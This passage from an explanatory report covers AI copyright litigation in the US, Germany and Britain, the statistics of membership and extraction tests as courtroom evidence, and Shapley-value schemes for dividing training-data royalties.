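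| The model itself contains a copy | Extraction probabilities, compared with those of unseen texts | How easy extraction has to be |
| An output infringes | Comparison of the output with the work, and the share of sampled chats that copy | Whether copyright protects the shared wording |
| The model harms the market for the work | Sales and licensing data | What sales would have been without the model |

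In the US, market harm usually comes up in arguments about fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. A developer can therefore admit to training on a book and still win if the court finds that the copying was fair use.

### Copying for training

In June 2025, two federal judges in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, as Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta* explains. But the judge in *Bartz* did not extend fair use to Anthropic's library of millions of books from pirate sites, and Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion.

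In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs offered too little evidence that Meta's models hurt the market for their books. The judge also noted that even prompts designed to extract training data could not get more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of the models. This is consistent with the very low extraction figures for Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*.

In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine. Its contractors wrote training questions from the headnotes in Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are editors' short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that this was not fair use, because ROSS used the headnotes for a purpose very similar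 to Westlaw's and meant to compete directly with it.

The evidence of copying came from comparing texts. An expert for ROSS identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the training questions but differed from the opinions they summarized. The trial judge checked them and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243. The opinions served as a control, like the reference model in a membership test, because two people summarizing the same opinion might both borrow its words.

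ROSS's software only quoted existing opinions, so lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for chatbots. Madigan (2026) gives the rights holders' view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance (2026) argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the court did fair use a disservice.

The largest case is still undecided. It combines a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those filed by the Authors Guild and the New York Times, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on November 6.

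### Whether training records make inference unnecessary

Before a US trial, each side must hand over relevant records, a process called discovery. This has left little need for membership tests in the main training cases. Lemley and Cooper note that the developers concede their training data contained copies of the works and defend the copying as fair use. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that, in a German case against the music generator Suno, nobody disputed that the company had trained on the songs.

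Tests remain useful before a lawsuit, when a rights holder has no access to the records and needs a reason to demand them. They can also help check the records, as when the test based on training order revealed an apparent error in a Pythia model's documentation. In the New York case, OpenAI says it used a blocklist to filter out the news publishers' websites. A membership test on their articles could give some indication of whether the filter worked, although copies on other websites could produce the same signal.

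According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works. US law allows damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, so the minimum would be about $8.1 billion if every work counted separately. OpenAI disputes this way of calculating damages, as well as the ownership and registration of millions of the works.

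Checking a random sample of 1,000 articles would estimate the share with valid registrations to within about three percentage points, but it wouldn't show which of the unsampled articles have them.

### Whether the model contains a copy

US law defines a copy as a material object from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. It doesn't specify how reliably the machine has to reproduce it. A language model stores statistical relationships instead of files. Lemley and Cooper consider the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful for deciding whether such a model is a copy, because courts have never had to rule on an object that only might produce the work.

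They predict that courts will take a functional approach, finding a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this the most likely outcome under current law but an unsatisfying policy, and suggest changes to the law. Lemley discloses that he represented the defendants in *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Andersen v. Stability AI*, and he had no clients as of July 2026.

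Under this approach, a court could find that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel but not of *Sandman Slim*. It would still have to make a legal decision about how much effort counts as straightforward. An expert can calculate that a passage needs an extraction probability of at least 6.7% for a user to have an even chance of success within 10 attempts, or 0.07% within 1,000 attempts.

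Cooper took a broader view in an earlier essay, *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024). It argues that a model that has memorized a work is legally a copy of it, and that extraction only reveals what training put there. The difference between the two approaches could decide a case about *The Da Vinci Code*, since Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of the novel but could output only a small part of it in a realistic number of attempts. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) objects to the research behind both approaches, arguing that many extraction studies do not clearly distinguish memorization, a technical property of a model, from copying in law.

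US courts have not yet ruled on the question, and European courts disagree with each other. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music collecting society, against OpenAI. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) summarizes the decision as holding that memorizing song lyrics in a model's weights is reproduction, even if the weights encode them only as probabilities. OpenAI's appeal was pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

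The same court ruled against Suno on July 31, 2026, in a case about six songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* emphasizes that relatively simple prompts could reproduce the songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges considered academic research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect version of the original. They ordered Suno to stop storing the songs in the model's parameters, but JUVE Patent reported that the judgment was not yet enforceable.

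Britain's High Court reached the opposite result in November 2025, holding in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty was due to argue its appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Munich rulings are compatible with Lemley and Cooper's prediction, because extraction was easy in the Suno case and the lyrics appeared in ChatGPT's answers. They don't show how the court would rule on a work that a model had memorized but almost never produced.

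### How often outputs copy

OpenAI told the New York court that, among 20 million sampled ChatGPT conversations, its expert had identified 24 instances of word-for-word copying, or 1.2 per million, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) by PayAuthors, a website that tracks these lawsuits. If the conversations are a random sample and the instances are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.8 to 1.8 per million.

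The choice of denominator matters more than the sampling error. Most people who use a chatbot aren't asking about a newspaper's articles. If one in 1,000 of the 20 million conversations concerned the publishers' work, and all 24 cases came from those 20,000, the rate among them would be 0.12%. A tiny overall rate can also produce a large total, since a billion conversations at 1.2 per million would contain 1,200 copies.

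In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026), a law professor, formally supports neither side but concludes that the case for treating training as fair use is strong. He argues that courts should judge outputs under realistic conditions, which would make a sample of real conversations better evidence than an extraction attack. An attack is still better evidence that the model contains a copy, because it tests what the weights can produce, whether or not anyone has asked for it.

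Courts may also hold developers responsible for individual outputs, however rare. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot.

A verbatim count misses other kinds of infringement, such as copying a plot and its characters in new words. Scharrenberg and Sun use a language model to judge such similarities. They found that Llama 3.2 models showed some stylistic similarity to a set of Dutch literary works even before being fine-tuned on them, so stylistic similarity is weak evidence of copying without a baseline. They acknowledge that legal experts need to validate the scores. Similarity also doesn't always mean infringement. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a chatbot that accurately summarizes a news article may have taken nothing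 that the publisher owns.

### Market harm

Membership tests and extraction probabilities cannot measure lost sales. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked evidence of such losses, although the judge was receptive to the theory of market dilution, in which large numbers of machine-written books reduce demand for human-written ones even if none of them copies a particular work.

An economist might test the theory by comparing sales in genres with many AI-written books and genres with few, before and after chatbots became popular. The comparison would be convincing only if sales in those genres would otherwise have followed similar trends. It would measure the effect of AI-written books in general, whereas a court may want to know how much of the harm came from one developer's use of one author's work. Sag's brief calls such collective harms speculative. The Copyright Alliance, which represents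 rights holders, argues that market harm counts and that developers already buy licences for training data.

If sales data are too noisy to show an effect in either direction, the side with the burden of proof on harm loses, so both sides care about who bears it. The news publishers say the defendants do, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

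### From a flagged document to a probability

If a test flags only 1% of the documents that a developer didn't use, the probability that the developer used a flagged document isn't necessarily 99%. A juror might conclude that it is after an expert testifies that the test flagged a publisher's document. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, and people also make it with p-values.

Niu and colleagues' test on scientific papers found 15.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, the probability that a flagged one is a member is

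$$\frac{0.156\,\pi}{0.156\,\pi+0.01\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The probability that a flagged candidate is a member is 94% if half the candidates are members, 63% if a tenth are, and 14% if one in a hundred is. The flag is equally strong evidence in all three cases, since it multiplies the odds of membership by 15.6 in each, but the probabilities differ because the starting odds do.

In a US civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A flag from this test would meet that standard only if at least 6% of the candidates were members. Estimating that share requires other evidence, such as records that the developer downloaded a collection containing many of the publisher's titles. Records showing that the developer used 90% of the catalog would be much stronger evidence than the flag.

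The result also depends on the false positive rate. If the comparison papers were a poor match and the true rate was 3%, the probability in the middle case would fall from 63% to 37%. An expert also can't multiply the odds by 15.6 for each flagged chapter of the same book, which would give a factor of 243 for two chapters, because the chapters aren't independent.

A negative result is weak evidence that a document was not in the training data. The test misses 84.4% of the documents that were, so a negative result lowers an initial 50% probability that the document was used only to 46%.

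### Tests chosen after seeing the data

An auditor makes many choices, including the score, the comparison texts, the passage length and the model version. If an auditor tries 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a book that the developer never used, the chance that at least one is significant is 64%. Reporting only the significant results would make a false accusation look well supported. A publisher can create the same problem by testing hundreds of books and suing over the few with the smallest p-values.

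Such selection is hard to detect in litigation. Under US procedure, a party can usually keep a consulting expert's work confidential if it does not call that expert to testify. It could therefore hire several consultants and present only the one whose results were favorable.

An expert can guard against this by recording the texts, the score and the threshold before querying the model, and by reporting every test. With 20 planned tests, a Bonferroni correction would count a result as significant only if its p-value were at most 0.0025. Alternatively, the expert can explore on half the documents and test once on the other half, as in dataset inference.

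Trying many prompts is less of a problem when the aim is to show that a model can reproduce a long passage. If the thousandth prompt produces 200 words of a novel that the prompt did not contain, coincidence is not a plausible explanation, even though the first 999 prompts failed. The expert should still report those failures, because they matter for any claim about how often a user would see the passage.

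### Standards for expert evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors a judge may consider, including whether the method is testable and peer-reviewed, its known or potential error rate, and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

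Planted random marks have the best-supported error rate, because the owner's random draw makes the p-value valid. Tests on ordinary text are easier to challenge, since an opposing expert can cite Zhang and colleagues' argument that nobody can calculate the false positive rate for a model that outsiders can't retrain. The auditor can respond with evidence that the comparison texts match the disputed ones, and with results from models whose training data are public, but the judge has to decide whether the suspect model is similar enough to those models. A published error rate should not count if the benchmark behind it actually measured the age of the texts.

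PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) describes an order by Judge Stein in the New York case that bars the authors from relying on a statistical study about AI books diluting the market. The judge did not base the exclusion on the study's methods. The authors had already said they would no longer use the study, so the order gives little guidance on how the judge would treat other evidence of market harm.

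### Dividing royalties by Shapley value

If developers have to pay, or choose to, somebody must divide the money. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng, Su and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing what a group earns together.

Imagine adding the data sources to a model one at a time in a random order. Each source's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings when it joins. For source $i$ among $n$ sources,

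$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where the sum covers every group $S$ without source $i$, and $v(S)$ is the value of a model trained on that group. For a given AI-generated work, Wang and colleagues measure this value by the logarithm of the probability that such a model would produce the work. Each owner's share of the royalty is its Shapley value divided by the total.

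Suppose a model with no licensed data has a value of 0. Adding only a newspaper's archive raises it to 4, adding only a novelist's books raises it to 2, and adding both raises it to 8. The newspaper contributes 4 if it joins first and 8 − 2 = 6 if it joins second, for an average of 5. The novelist contributes 2 or 4, for an average of 3. The newspaper therefore gets 62.5% of the royalty and the novelist 37.5%.

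If two newspapers covered the same events and either archive alone is worth 6, the same as both together, the Shapley value gives each newspaper 3. A simpler rule would pay each owner for the value lost when the developer removes only that owner's data. Under that rule neither newspaper would be paid, because removing one archive would change nothing while the other remained.

The exact calculation needs a model for every possible group of sources, which means four models for two owners and more than a million for 20. Developers can instead average over a random sample of the orders in which owners are added, but 100 orders of 20 owners could still take up to 2,000 training runs. Wang and colleagues identified the most relevant sources in experiments on generated artwork, but a language model trained on millions of owners' works is a much harder case. Developers could group the owners or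 fine-tune one base model on different subsets, but the answer would then depend on how they chose the groups or did the fine-tuning.

Noise also makes a single book's share hard to estimate. One novel changes a large model so little that two training runs on identical data might differ by more than the novel's contribution. The novel's estimated share could then be mostly due to chance, or even negative. Estimating one share for thousands of books together is more reliable, but the publishers or a collecting society would then need another rule to divide that share among authors.

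The Shapley value can also reward duplication, as Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar pointed out in *A Marketplace for Data* (2019). If one of the two newspapers registered a copy of its archive under another name, the three interchangeable sources would be worth 2 each, and that newspaper would collect 4 instead of 3.

The legal objection is that contributing to a model's output is different from using protected expression. A reference book might earn a large share because the model learned facts from it, and anyone may use facts freely. Sag's brief goes further and argues that rights holders cannot control markets for transformative uses, and that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. The Copyright Alliance points to existing deals as evidence that licensing works. Those deals don't require a Shapley calculation, because a publisher and a developer can negotiate a price.
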